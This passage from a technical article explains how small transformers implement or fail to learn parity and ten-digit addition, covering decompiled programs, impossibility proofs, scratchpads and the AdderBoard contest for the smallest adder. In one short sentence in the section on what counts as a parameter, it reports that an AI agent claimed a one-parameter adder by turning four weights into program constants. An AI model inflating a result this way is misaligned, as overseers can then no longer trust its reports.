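Models that generalise are usually decompilable, and vice versa, but neither property guarantees the other. For the interleaved votes, the method recovered programs from two of the ten models, although none of the ten generalised. Training can be unreliable even when a short program exists, and the table shows that only one model in ten learned to count correctly on longer inputs. Training found the same program every time on some tasks and several different programs on others.

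The method also involves human choices. Primitives replaced only 34% of the attention operations, 30% of the output tables and 19% of the feed-forward operations in the published programs. People had to interpret the rest, and a different library of primitives might have produced different descriptions. Substituting primitives sometimes made a program less accurate. The match fell from 94% to 86% for one counting model and from 92% to 80% for one interleaved-majority model, both below the 90% threshold that the researchers had applied before this step. Other programs for the same two tasks stayed above it.

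The programs also contain some numbers that were not in the original model. The method trains constants to replace the deleted connections and often refits the feed-forward layers so that each handles a single input. A program that matches the model therefore shows that the remaining paths are enough to reproduce its behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the original network used every number in the same way.

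These results apply to models with at most four layers, each trained on one task. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data is varied. They suggest it might contain small programs for particular tasks, and the induction heads found in real language models make this plausible. They have not yet tested the method on a real language model.

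### Training models that are already programs

Another approach is to train a transformer that people can read as a program. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) does this by restricting the model during training. Variables take discrete values, and each attention head attends to a single position instead of spreading its weight over several. Each head also writes its output to its own part of the residual stream, whereas an ordinary transformer adds the heads' outputs together.

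Transformer Programs avoid most of the problems of decompilation, since they have no layer normalisation to approximate and no pruned copy that might differ from the original. But their architecture is restricted so that training can find only readable solutions. They show that an optimiser can reach a readable algorithm under that restriction. The programs recovered for copying, sorting and majority are stronger evidence about ordinary transformers, because nothing in the architecture forced those models to be readable.

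## Parity: weights that exist and that training misses

The parity of a string of bits is odd if the string has an odd number of 1s and even otherwise, so the parity of 1 0 1 1 is odd. Flipping any bit changes the parity, whereas flipping one bit changes a majority vote only when the result is close.

Hahn proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) that no transformer with hard attention computes parity at every length. Fixing a well-chosen small share of the bits makes them attract nearly all the attention, so the output depends on only a limited number of the others. Flipping one of the ignored bits changes the parity but not the output. Softmax attention gives every position some weight, so this proof does not apply to it.

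### Counting the 1s and checking a position

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, set the weights of a two-layer softmax transformer that computes parity at any length. The network counts the 1s, finds the position with that number, and checks whether the position is odd or even.

The input starts with a marker at position 0, and n counts the marker as well as the bits, so a four-bit string has n = 5. The positional encoding gives each position i the fraction i/n and a sign, +1 for even positions and −1 for odd ones. On 1 0 1 1, the network takes these steps:

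1. Uniform attention averages the bits and the marker flags. If the string has k ones, every position receives k/n and 1/n, here 3/5 and 1/5.
2. The feed-forward layer marks position k. At each position i it computes

   mark(i) = ReLU((k − i − 1)/n) − 2 ReLU((k − i)/n) + ReLU((k − i + 1)/n)

This is 1/n when i = k and 0 at every other position. At position 3 it gives 0 − 0 + 1/5, and at position 2 it gives 0 − 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.
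3. Two attention heads in the second layer read the marks from the position of the marker token. One gives odd positions a score of 1 and even positions −1, and the other does the reverse. The output is the first head's average minus the second's.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | marker | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 | 0 |
| Weight in the head that favours odd positions | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
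| Weight in the head that favours even positions | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The output is (0.416 − 0.041)/5, or about 0.075. It is positive, so the network predicts "odd", with a probability of 51.9%. For the input 1 0 1 0, the mark moves to position 2, the output is about −0.050, and the probability of "odd" falls to 48.8%.

Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 bits, and it was always right. But its confidence shrinks quickly as strings get longer. For a string of even length n, the output is ±2 tanh(1)/n², which gives the correct answer a probability of 50.004% when n = 100. The network also has to store fractions that differ by only 1/n, so it needs more precision for longer strings.

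Layer normalisation can restore the confidence. It divides a vector by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0, it scales even a tiny output up to a standard size. Real implementations use a positive ε, such as 0.00001, so the confidence still fades on long strings.

Later constructions removed other unrealistic features. Chiang and Cholak's encoding i/n depends on the input length, which is unknown in advance when a model generates text. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) avoids this dependence with three layers, but every position must be able to attend to the whole input. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, give a four-layer construction that uses softmax, works with or without a mask, and does not need layer normalisation or the input length.

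They also prove that one layer is never enough to compute parity. Their proof uses average sensitivity, the number of bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity it is n. For majority on five bits it is 1.875, because 20 of the 32 strings are split three to two, and flipping any of the three majority bits changes the answer. The average sensitivity of majority grows only like √n. In a one-layer transformer, each attention head outputs ratios of sums to which every bit contributes separately. The rest of the network can only combine and compare a fixed number of these sums, which keeps the average sensitivity close to √n at most.

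Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encodings as their construction. These models did not learn parity, and neither did models trained with many other settings.

### Three programs for the same task

*ALTA* is a compiler for transformers that reuse the same weights in every layer. An ALTA program describes the feed-forward layer as a list of if-then rules, and the compiler gives each rule one hidden unit. ALTA's developers wrote three programs for parity, which can be compared with trained models.

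Two of them work through the string one bit per layer. Each position starts with its own bit as its parity bit, and only the first position counts as done. In every layer, the position to the right of the last one done adds its neighbour's parity bit to its own, with 1 + 1 = 0. On 1 0 1 1 this gives:

| After layer | Parity bits | Positions done |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 1 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 2 |
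| 2 | 1 1 0 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 1 | 4 |

The last bit is 1, so the parity is odd. The program Sequential (Absolute) finds a neighbour by its number, so position 7 attends to position 6. In Sequential (Relative), each position always attends one step to the left. This second program needs only seven rules and four yes-or-no variables, so longer strings don't need more precision, but they do need more layers.

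The third program, Sum + Modulo, uses a single layer. Attention counts the 1s with the same trick as Tracr, and the feed-forward layer uses a lookup table to determine whether the count is odd. The table needs an entry for every possible count, so it grows with the input length. The program therefore does not contradict the one-layer impossibility proof, which concerns a single fixed network for all lengths.

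The compiled version of each program scored 100% on strings of up to 40 bits. The developers then trained models on strings of up to 20 bits in two ways. Some models received only strings and correct answers (end-to-end training). Others were also given the intermediate steps (trace supervision). For trace supervision, the developers ran a program on the training strings, recorded every variable before and after each feed-forward layer, and trained the layer to turn the first set of values into the second. The compiler supplied all the other weights.

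| Model | Up to 20 bits | 21 to 40 bits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace supervision, Sequential (Relative) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trace supervision, Sequential (Absolute) | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Trace supervision, Sum + Modulo | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| End-to-end, relative positions (four models) | 100% | 54–65% | 48–52% |
| End-to-end, absolute positions (four models) | 100% | 49–52% | 50–52% |

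Unlike Chiang and Cholak's models, the end-to-end models learned parity on short strings. They were also much larger, and their training data contained roughly equal numbers of examples for each count of 1s.

On longer strings, the models with relative positions behaved like Sum + Modulo with a table missing the entries that training never used. They did better than chance only on strings with no more 1s than they had seen in training. One of these models had 40 layers with shared weights, enough to run the seven-rule program on every test string, but it scored 54%. The models with absolute positions did not generalize to longer strings at all, so they resemble Sum + Modulo less. Accuracy alone does not show that any trained model contains a table of counts.

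Parity is probably difficult for reasons besides unseen counts. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* describes models trained to accept a string only if its number of a's is even and no greater than a fixed limit. With a low limit, a model never has to check the parity of a count it has not seen, but these models still failed to generalise to longer strings. The same architecture stayed above 96% on majority tasks with similar limits.

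### Which rules the training data determines

ALTA's developers could predict the trace-supervised models' failures without training anything. For each program, they removed every rule that it never uses on the training strings and reset the encodings of positions that never occur there, which gives the minimal version of the program for that data. Minimal Sum + Modulo has no rules for more than 20 ones, and minimal Sequential (Absolute) has no usable encodings beyond position 20. Sequential (Relative) uses all seven of its rules on short strings, so it loses nothing and still works at any length.

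They also proved a theorem about the feed-forward weights under trace supervision. A set of rules is minimal if removing any rule, or any condition of a rule, would change the output on some training example. The theorem uses the loss

loss = reconstruction error + α × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

where α is between 0 and 1. If the rules are minimal, the compiled weights are a strict local optimum, in the sense that a small change to any single weight increases the loss. If the rules are not minimal, the compiled weights are not such an optimum.

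Suppose a rule covers strings with 25 ones and the training data has no such strings. The rule's weights never affect the reconstruction error, so shrinking them lowers the loss. For a rule that applies to some of the training data, reducing a weight of 1 by 0.01 lowers the penalty by 0.01α but raises the reconstruction error by at least 0.01, so the loss rises.

Training could stop at a local optimum, but the theorem does not show that it will get there. The theorem also covers only changes to one weight at a time and assumes that the model sees the intermediate steps. The end-to-end models suggest how much this last assumption matters. Minimal Sum + Modulo has 31 rules and Sequential (Relative) has seven. If training favoured short programs, as the RASP-L conjecture assumes, and ALTA rules were the right measure of length, the models should have tended to learn the sequential one. ALTA's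 developers suggest that training may favour algorithms that need few layers.

### An objective that prefers the construction

Training can miss a construction because the objective does not favour those weights, or because the optimiser cannot find them. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, separated these explanations with an experiment on parity.

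Ordinary training only rewards correct predictions, so it has almost no reason to choose between two models that both fit the training data. Shaw and colleagues added a cost for the complexity of the weights. Their objective measures how many bits a sender would need to describe a model, and then to correct its predictions, for a receiver who knows the inputs but not the answers:

total bits = KL(q ‖ p) − log₂ P(answers | inputs)

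Here p is a prior distribution over weights. Groups of weights share it, and training can adjust it. The model stores each weight as a narrow distribution q instead of a single number. The KL term measures how far q departs from p and is small when many weights cluster around a few values. In theory, as models get larger, the best score under such an objective approaches that of the shortest computer program for the data, up to a constant.

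Their transformer had 42 layers and a width of 128. They trained on 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 bits and tested on strings of 21 to 40 bits. One model started from compiled weights for the Sequential (Relative) program, with the direction reversed, and the others from random weights.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the model | Bits for the answers | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
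|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | – | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The compiled weights score far better on the objective, with about 3,000 times fewer bits, and they generalise perfectly. The architecture can also represent them, so training from a random start failed because of the optimisation. The objective would have been at fault if the randomly started model had scored below 870 bits and still failed on longer strings. The experiment doesn't show that the compiled weights are the best possible under this objective, since another solution might score even lower.

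Shaw and colleagues investigated why training misses such weights, using a much smaller network that only had to copy four bits. In their hand-set solution, the prior had several narrow peaks, one for each value that the weights take. When they trained from a random start, the prior collapsed into a single peak, which increased the penalty on precise weights. They suggest this collapse as one possible cause. On parity they also tried plain stochastic gradient descent instead of the Adam optimiser, and accuracy on longer strings fell to 49.6%. They did not search the possible starting distributions exhaustively, so a better way of optimising the same objective may exist.

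### Why the solutions are steep

Training may have to set a weight very precisely, as in Chiang and Cholak's construction, where one weight multiplies the average number of 1s and should equal 1. For a string with 100 ones, a weight of 1.01 produces a mark at position 101, which makes the answer wrong, while 1.02 moves the mark to position 102, which makes it right again. When Chiang and Cholak varied this weight, the loss oscillated so rapidly that even at a slightly wrong value, it gave gradient descent little guidance back to the solution.

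Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, show that the problem is more general. With bounded weights, flipping one bit can change the output at another position by at most

C · β(x) · β(x′) / n

where x and x′ are the strings before and after the flip, and C does not depend on their length. The factor β measures how much layer normalisation amplifies small differences, multiplied over all the layers. To answer parity with a fixed level of confidence, the output has to change by a fixed amount for every flip. The product β(x)β(x′) must therefore grow at least in proportion to n.

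Layer normalisation amplifies a vector strongly only when the vector's entries are nearly equal. If the entries differ by about 0.001 and normalisation stretches these differences to about 1, then a change of 0.001 caused by slightly different weights also grows to about 1, and can make the answer wrong. A solution for parity therefore sits in a steep minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss sharply. Majority needs this amplification only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are close. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, the loss around trained models became steeper with input length for parity but hardly changed for majority.

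This explains why parity gets harder to learn as strings get longer, but steepness alone does not prove that an optimiser cannot reach a minimum. The argument also doesn't directly explain why models that have learned parity on 20 bits fail on 40. Missing entries in a table of counts seem a better explanation for that. Finally, the argument assumes a fixed number of layers, whereas ALTA's sequential programs use about one layer per bit, so it doesn't explain why the optimiser failed to find the 870-bit solution.

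### Regions with zero volume

Kövér and colleagues study the same amplification but ask how much of the space of possible weights could compute parity. They require a margin, meaning the output must be above a fixed positive number for one answer and below its negative for the other.

If ε is positive, layer normalisation can amplify only up to a limit. On long enough strings, flipping one bit then has too little effect to cross the margin, so no transformer computes parity, or even majority, with a fixed margin at every length. With ε = 0.00001 and two layers, β can reach about 100,000 for each string, so the bound may not matter until strings reach around ten billion bits, depending on C.

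The main theorem concerns ε = 0, where the amplification has no limit. Take a transformer of width D with L layers and draw its weights at random from a bounded region. With probability 1, for every sufficiently large length n, there are at least

n^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings on which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Large amplification requires all D entries of a vector to be almost equal, which is very unlikely for random weights when D is large. On most strings the amplification therefore grows too slowly to make up for the factor 1/n.

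Flipping any bit of a string changes its parity. The weights that compute parity with a fixed margin at all lengths therefore form a set of measure zero, so a random draw has zero probability of landing in it. The weights that do so at any single length may still form a set with some volume.

Kövér and colleagues call parity "provably unlearnable" on the basis of a proof about random initialisation. Training changes the initial weights, so it can reach values that a random draw would miss. For example, if a model predicts y = wx and the data follow y = 2x, a randomly drawn w equals 2 with probability zero, but gradient descent converges on 2.

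Kövér and colleagues connect the theorem to training with an indirect argument. If training worked like Bayesian inference, which reweights the random starting points by how well they fit the data, a region with zero probability at the start would still have zero probability at the end. They acknowledge that training is not exactly like this, and cite results that link how well networks generalise to the volume of the weights that compute the target function. In their own experiments, trained models remained biased towards functions with low sensitivity, and the models trained on parity never reached the right pattern of sensitivities. This evidence supports the inference about training but does not prove it.

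The theorem also applies to reporting the first bit of a string. Flipping that bit always changes the answer, so this task has zero volume too. But Kövér and colleagues found that transformers reliably learn it at moderate lengths, so zero volume can't explain why training succeeds on this task and fails on parity. The two tasks do differ in average sensitivity, which is 1 for the first-bit task and n for parity. The theorem may still indicate difficulty with longer strings. Chiang and Cholak trained models to report the first bit of short strings. At length 1,000, the models made mistakes, and those trained at length 10 did hardly better than guessing.

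Depth also limits the theorem, because the guaranteed number of strings grows with n only if D − 1 is more than ten times L. Shaw and colleagues' transformer, with a width of 128 and 42 layers, falls far short of this, and it also used a different kind of normalisation.

### Writing down the running parity

A scratchpad removes much of the difficulty. For 1 0 1 1, the model can write the running parity 1 1 0 1 and take the last token as its answer. Each token it writes depends only on the previous one and one new input bit, so no step is sensitive to more than two symbols. The sequential ALTA programs do the same calculation across layers instead of across tokens.

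*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that models with a scratchpad scored 100% at every length tested from 8 to 256. When the researchers erased the scratchpad, accuracy fell to between 49% and 51%, so the models depended on it. Models without a scratchpad could also learn parity if they were trained to predict the running parity at each position. Four-layer models succeeded in 15 of 18 runs this way, but training on the final answer alone failed. As with ALTA's trace supervision, the models needed information about the intermediate steps.

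Extra scratchpad tokens may not help if their content is meaningless. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that, with hard attention, a scratchpad filled with meaningless dots would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the input. The paper also gives a construction that uses 2ᴺ + 2 tokens for N bits, in which nearly every dot checks for one possible input string. For 20 bits, this is more than a million tokens.

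A model trained on a correct scratchpad may still fail on longer strings. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), this happened to models trained on a straightforward scratchpad for parity. Models trained on a format that encodes changes of value worked on strings up to twice as long as those in training. This format was designed so that every step has a C-RASP program, although parity itself has none.

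*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) also gives theoretical support for the scratchpad. It derives an upper bound on a trained model's error on parity, and this bound is much lower when the model writes out its steps. The higher bound without steps does not prove that learning parity without them is hard, because the actual error could be far below it.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies whether the written steps can later be removed when a model learns the parity of a secret subset of the bits. For four secret bits among eight, the scratchpad records the parity of each of two pairs, then the parity of all four. Training gradually replaces these written steps with blank tokens, so the model has to compute them in its layers. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) uses no written steps. The model first learns the parity of a few bits,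 adds its own internal vector to the input as a new token, and then learns to combine that token with one more bit. This worked much better than training on the same sequence of tasks without the added tokens, though someone still has to choose the intermediate tasks and their order.

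## Ten-digit addition: the smallest hand-coded and trained models

General weights for parity are hard to find by training, but training does find weights that add two numbers of a fixed length, so hand-built and trained adders can be compared by size. AdderBoard is a public contest, begun in February 2026, to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. It ranks hand-coded and trained weights separately.

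The contest grew out of a test by its organiser, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who told two coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could for ten-digit addition. Claude Code's model had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644.

### The rules and the records

A model qualifies if it gets at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. The test program also tries ten edge cases, such as sums with the longest possible chain of carries. The model has to use self-attention and write its answer one digit at a time, and the code that runs it may not contain anything specific to addition. Contestants can choose the input format, so they may write the numbers with the units digit first.

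A model's size is its number of unique parameters, so a matrix used in two places counts once. Fixed positional encodings, such as sines and cosines, don't count, but learned ones do. In the trained category, the training algorithm has to be generic, one that would also work for other models and data.

| Date (2026) | Hand-coded | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the contest | – | 1,644 |
| 28 February | 36 | 311 |
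| March | – | 57 (not on the April board) |
| April, on the board | 10 | 62 |
| October | 5 | – |

The February figures come from a discussion thread, *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers* (ks2048, 2026). The five-parameter model passes the contest's test program, and its developer has submitted it to the board. Before that, the hand-coded record was ten parameters, or six if a disputed entry counts.

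### A five-parameter adder, step by step

*Infinity Machine* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) describes how an AI agent designed the five-parameter model from the contest rules alone, in eight minutes and for $1.05. The agent worked out the weights instead of training them. The model has one layer with two attention heads and gets all 10,010 test sums right.

The input is the first number, a 0, the second number and another 0, with each number written units digit first. The model then writes the answer in the same order. Digits in the same column are always 11 places apart, and the positional encoding is a sinusoid that repeats every 11 places, so these digits have the same position vector and attention can line them up.

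One head reads the column that the model is about to answer and averages its two digits. The other reads the previous column, which by then also contains an answer digit. Call the sum of that column's two input digits s and its answer digit o. From these, the network computes (s − o)/3. (A plain average would give (s + o)/3, but o is also the newest token, so the network can subtract it.)

If the previous column produced a carry, s − o is 10, or 9 if that column also received a carry. Otherwise, s − o is 0 or −1. After division by 3, a threshold of 1.5 separates the two cases, and a sigmoid function (a smooth step from 0 to 1) turns the result into a carry c that is almost exactly 1 or 0.

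The model then gives each possible answer digit k a score:

score(k) = cos(2π(a + b + c − k)/10)

Here a and b are the column's two digits. The cosine is highest when k equals the column's total or differs from it by ten, so the tens digit of the total drops out automatically. For 58 + 67, the steps are:

| Column | Digits | s − o in previous column | Divided by 3 | Carry | Total | Answer digit |
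|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8, 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Tens | 5, 6 | 15 − 5 = 10 | 3.33 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 0, 0 | 11 − 2 = 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thousands | 0, 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The five parameters are the scale of the digit embeddings (2π/10, which the scoring step reuses), the sharpness of the attention, the steepness of the sigmoid, its threshold, and a factor of 2 that turns the average of two digits into their sum. The model never has to look back more than one column, even for 9,999,999,999 + 1, because each answer digit already reflects any carry into its column.

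### An adder that never carries

The contestant alexlitz built the 36-parameter model that led the hand-coded ranking in February. According to *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, the model writes the most significant digit first and has no carries.

Its first layer gives every position a power of ten using ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. The slope is set so that the weight on a marker falls by a factor of ten at each step. The feed-forward layer multiplies each digit by its power of ten. The second layer averages the products, counting the answer digits as negative, so the result is proportional to the amount the model still has to write.

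The next digit is the one whose value plus 0.5 is closest to the unwritten part of the sum, divided by the digit's place value. For 58 + 67, the sum is 125. At the hundreds place this is 1.25, which is closer to 1.5 than to 0.5 or 2.5, so the model writes 1. The remaining 25 is 2.5 at the tens place, so it writes 2. The last digit needs a small adjustment because there is no remainder to round down.

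This method stores an 11-digit number in a single activation. Ordinary 32-bit numbers hold only about seven decimal digits, so the model needs 64-bit ones, which people almost never use to train neural networks.

### How contestants shrank the trained models

Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder*, reduced a 242-parameter trained model to 57 parameters in twelve steps, with help from Claude. The 57-parameter model gets all 10,010 test sums right. Its parameters are spread as follows:

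| Part | Parameters | What keeps it small |
|---|---|---|
| Digit embeddings | 3 | The ten digits lie evenly spaced on an arc, instead of having 20 separate numbers |
| Positions | 6 | Only two special positions have learned vectors |
| Queries and keys | 13 | Both use one 4 × 3 matrix, with a learned angle that rotates the queries |
| Attention output | 10 | A column times a row replaces a full 5 × 5 matrix |
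| First feed-forward matrix | 10 | There are two hidden units and no biases |
| Shared matrix | 10 | It serves as the value matrix, the second feed-forward matrix and the output layer |
| Normalisation | 5 | Three normalisation steps use the same scales |

Most of these savings come from weight tying, or using the same weights in several places. The attention output uses a low-rank factorisation, which replaces a large matrix with a product of smaller ones. Other contestants used the same methods. The 62-parameter model on the board also places its digits on an arc and ties most of its matrices. Another contestant got a 275-parameter model by cutting down the matrices of the 311-parameter one.

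Zarechnev found many of the savings by training a larger model, looking for regularities in its weights and building them into the next version. For example, one version let the digits lie on an ellipse, but after training its axes differed by only 0.5%, so the next version used a circle. A restriction could also fail at one model size and work at another. Sharing the normalisation scales reduced accuracy to 61.5% in a 170-parameter model but did no harm in a 74-parameter one.

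The models first learned to get many individual digits right. Then, within a few thousand training steps, they jumped from almost no correct sums to more than 90% correct. Researchers call such a late jump grokking. At first, the jump happened for only about one in ten random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data.

Long chains of carries are hard to learn because they are rare. Two random digits sum to at least 10 in 45% of cases and to exactly 9 in 10%. A carry that starts in the units column and passes through all nine others therefore occurs in about one in two billion random sums.

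Zarechnev raised the share of carry-heavy examples from 30% to 80% at the start of training, then reduced it to zero on a fixed schedule. Previously, the training program had removed these examples as soon as accuracy on single digits passed 90%. Accuracy then fell, the examples came back, and the cycle repeated. With the new curriculum, all three seeds succeeded.

The reported rise in success rate from about 10% to 100% is based on three successes in a row. If the true rate were still 10%, this would happen only 0.1% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But a true rate of 50% would produce three successes one time in eight. The comparison was also between models with 75 and 74 parameters, not the final 57-parameter model.

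*67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* explains how an earlier version works. Attention gives about half its weight to each of the two digits in a column, which averages their points on the arc. One coordinate of the average rises with the digits' sum, and the two hidden units detect whether the sum is at least 10. A column that sums to 9 also produces a carry if it receives one, so the model must also use other information to pass the edge cases.

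Zarechnev is not entirely consistent about how the models handle longer carry chains. The first claim is that a one-layer model can't use its earlier answer digits for this, although those digits are already in the input when the answer is written units first. Zarechnev later says that the 57-parameter model does pass carries along through its outputs, as the five-parameter construction does.

### What the gap measures

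Papailiopoulos attributes the gap between the two rankings to the fact that gradient descent doesn't have to find hand-coded weights. Zarechnev similarly attributes it to training without knowing the solution in advance, and put the ratio of trained to hand-coded parameters at 1.43, based on a trained model with 57 parameters and hand-coded models with 36 to 40. The ratio is 5.7 with the ten-parameter hand-coded model and 11.4 with the five-parameter one. It grew because people and AI agents found smaller hand-coded models, not because training got harder.

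Both records are upper limits. A transformer can represent ten-digit addition with five parameters and learn it with 57, but further searching could lower either number. The gap between them therefore partly reflects how much effort people have put into each category.

A model's size also depends on what counts as a parameter. The 36-parameter model has 95 nonzero weights, but alexlitz doesn't count those that only copy a value. In *TinyAdder*, which contains code for several versions, alexlitz gets the number down to nine by reusing values aggressively and admits that this pushes the rules. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan reports that an agent later claimed a one-parameter adder after turning four of the five weights into constants in the program. A stricter count restored the total to five.

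The trained models also benefit from constants that AdderBoard's rules leave out of the parameter count. Zarechnev's 74-parameter model learned a positional encoding with an amplitude of 3.56 and a rise of 0.17 per position. The 57-parameter model fixes these at 3.5 and 0.15, so some of what training found in larger models is now part of the architecture. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets stricter rules for a rival contest, which also counts frozen parameters and most other stored numbers.

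Besides how their weights were set, the models differ in architecture and numerical precision. The ten-parameter hand-coded model uses two-entry vectors, while the 62-parameter trained model uses three-entry vectors and a larger attention head. The five-parameter model uses a cosine and a sigmoid chosen for this task, and the 36-parameter model depends on 64-bit numbers.

A fairer test would train a hand-coded winner's architecture from random weights. In the February thread, ks2048 asked whether anyone had tried this. Alexlitz replied that gradient descent is unlikely to find the 36-parameter model because it needs 64-bit numbers, but reported no experiment. Alexlitz also expects the model's very large output scores to make training unstable. No contestant appears to have published such a run for any hand-coded winner.

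The five-parameter model would be a good candidate. Its weights don't have to be as exact as those of the parity construction in the previous section. The embedding scale can be off by 4% and the cosine still gives the right digit. But the sigmoid is so steep that it is almost flat away from its threshold, so gradient descent gets very little information about how to correct the carry.

The nearest evidence comes from a different architecture. In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Liu replaced attention with short convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions using fixed weights. Liu estimated that about ten parameters should be enough to reach the contest's 99% target, but trained a network with 181. The convolution weights must be in the ratio 1 : 10 : 100, which is hard to learn, and some hidden units can stop responding during training. The trained network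 learned weights in roughly that ratio. This suggests that the extra parameters helped training reach the planned solution, though Liu did not report how small the trained network could have been.

### What an ordinarily trained adder does

The contest's trained models are atypical because their designers built so much structure into them. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2024) trained and studied a more ordinary one-layer transformer with three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers. The training data contained 1.8 million of the ten billion possible sums.

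This model writes the most significant digit first, so it has to predict carries from columns it has not answered yet. For a digit in the middle of the answer, each head reads a different column:

- The column itself, where the head finds the sum of the two digits without any tens digit.
- The next column to the right, where the head distinguishes a sum of at least 10, a sum of exactly 9 and anything lower.
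- The column after that, where the head detects whether the sum is at least 10.

The feed-forward layer adds 1 if the next column sums to at least 10, or if it sums to 9 and the column after it sums to at least 10. Quirke and Barez think the layer has memorised the right digit for each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, but they did not test this.

They tested the heads by replacing each one's output with its average. Doing this to the head that adds the column's own digits raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing it to either of the other two raised the loss only to 0.08, as one would expect if they handle carries.

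The explanation also predicts a failure, which Quirke and Barez confirmed. The model can add 45 and 55, where the carry from the units passes through one column that sums to 9, but its loss is high on sums like 445 + 555, where the carry passes through two such columns. The model computes the thousands digit from the hundreds and tens columns, which both sum to 9, so it doesn't account for the carry from the units.

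A ten-digit model that failed whenever a carry passed through two or more columns would miss AdderBoard's 99% threshold. Such a carry starts in a given column with probability 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 and can start in eight columns, so the model would get about 3.6% of random sums wrong. If it failed only when a carry passed through three or more columns, the error rate would fall to about 0.3%, and the model would qualify even if it failed all ten edge cases. Qualifying is therefore weak evidence that a model implements a complete carry algorithm, unless it also passes the edge cases.

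The trained model and the five-parameter construction both use attention to line up digits by position, and both work out carries separately from the sum of the current column. The biggest difference comes from the order of the digits. With units first, the previous answer digit shows whether there was a carry, so looking back one column is enough. With the most significant digit first, a model that works column by column has to look ahead along the whole chain of carries. The 36-parameter model avoids this by calculating the entire sum before it writes the first digit, but this requires a second layer and 64-bit numbers.

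## Input formats and positional encodings that make addition learnable

The adders in the previous section had to handle only ten digits. Adding numbers longer than any in the training data requires an algorithm that works at every length, and ordinary training rarely produces one for addition. According to the RASP-L conjecture, transformers tend to learn a solution that generalizes across lengths if a short program solves the task. A designer can therefore write the program by hand, find the step that makes it long or impossible, and change the input so that step is unnecessary.

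### What makes ordinary addition awkward

Take 653 + 49 = 702, with zeros in front so that every number has four digits:

```
0653+0049=0702
```

To write an answer digit, a model needs the two digits in the same column. Here they are five and ten places before the answer digit, but in a sum of 51-digit numbers they are 52 and 104 places before it. A model that has learned the distances for short sums will therefore attend to the wrong positions in long ones. An ordinary program would divide the length of the input by two to find where the second number starts, but RASP-L forbids such arithmetic on positions.

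Carrying causes a separate problem, because a model that writes the leftmost digit first has to look ahead along the chain of carries, as the five-digit adder in the previous section does. Here the hundreds digit is 7 only because 3 + 9 produces a carry, which passes through 5 + 4. An ordinary program would loop over the columns from the right, but RASP-L has no loops.

### Reversed digits and index hints

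*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* removes both steps by changing the format. Writing the answer with the units first means that each carry is known by the time the model needs it. To mark the columns, the researchers put a letter, called an index hint, before every digit:

```
a0b6c5d3+a0b0c4d9=d2c0b7a0
```

The model can now find the matching digits by searching for the same letter, much as an induction head does, and the distance no longer matters. Leaving out the lines that produce the hints themselves, the program becomes:

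```
pair_sum = sum of the two digits marked with the current hint
carry    = previous pair_sum > 9, or
           previous pair_sum = 9 and previous answer digit = 0
digit    = (pair_sum + carry) mod 10
```

| Hint | Digits | Pair sum | Previous pair sum | Previous answer digit | Carry | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 3, 9 | 12 | – | – | 0 | 2 |
| c | 5, 4 | 9 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
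| b | 6, 0 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| a | 0, 0 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

In the row for b, the previous digits sum to 9 but the previous answer digit is 0. That column must have received a carry, so it also produces one.

A RASP-L program can also add numbers in the usual digit order, but it is much longer. It has to find in advance where each carry will end. Reading from the left, it counts the columns whose digits do not sum to 9. For the pair sums 0, 6, 9 and 12, the counts are 1, 2, 2 and 3. The carry from the units column, whose count is 3, ends at the leftmost column with a count of 2, which is the 6. The 9 in between receives a carry because the column to its left did.

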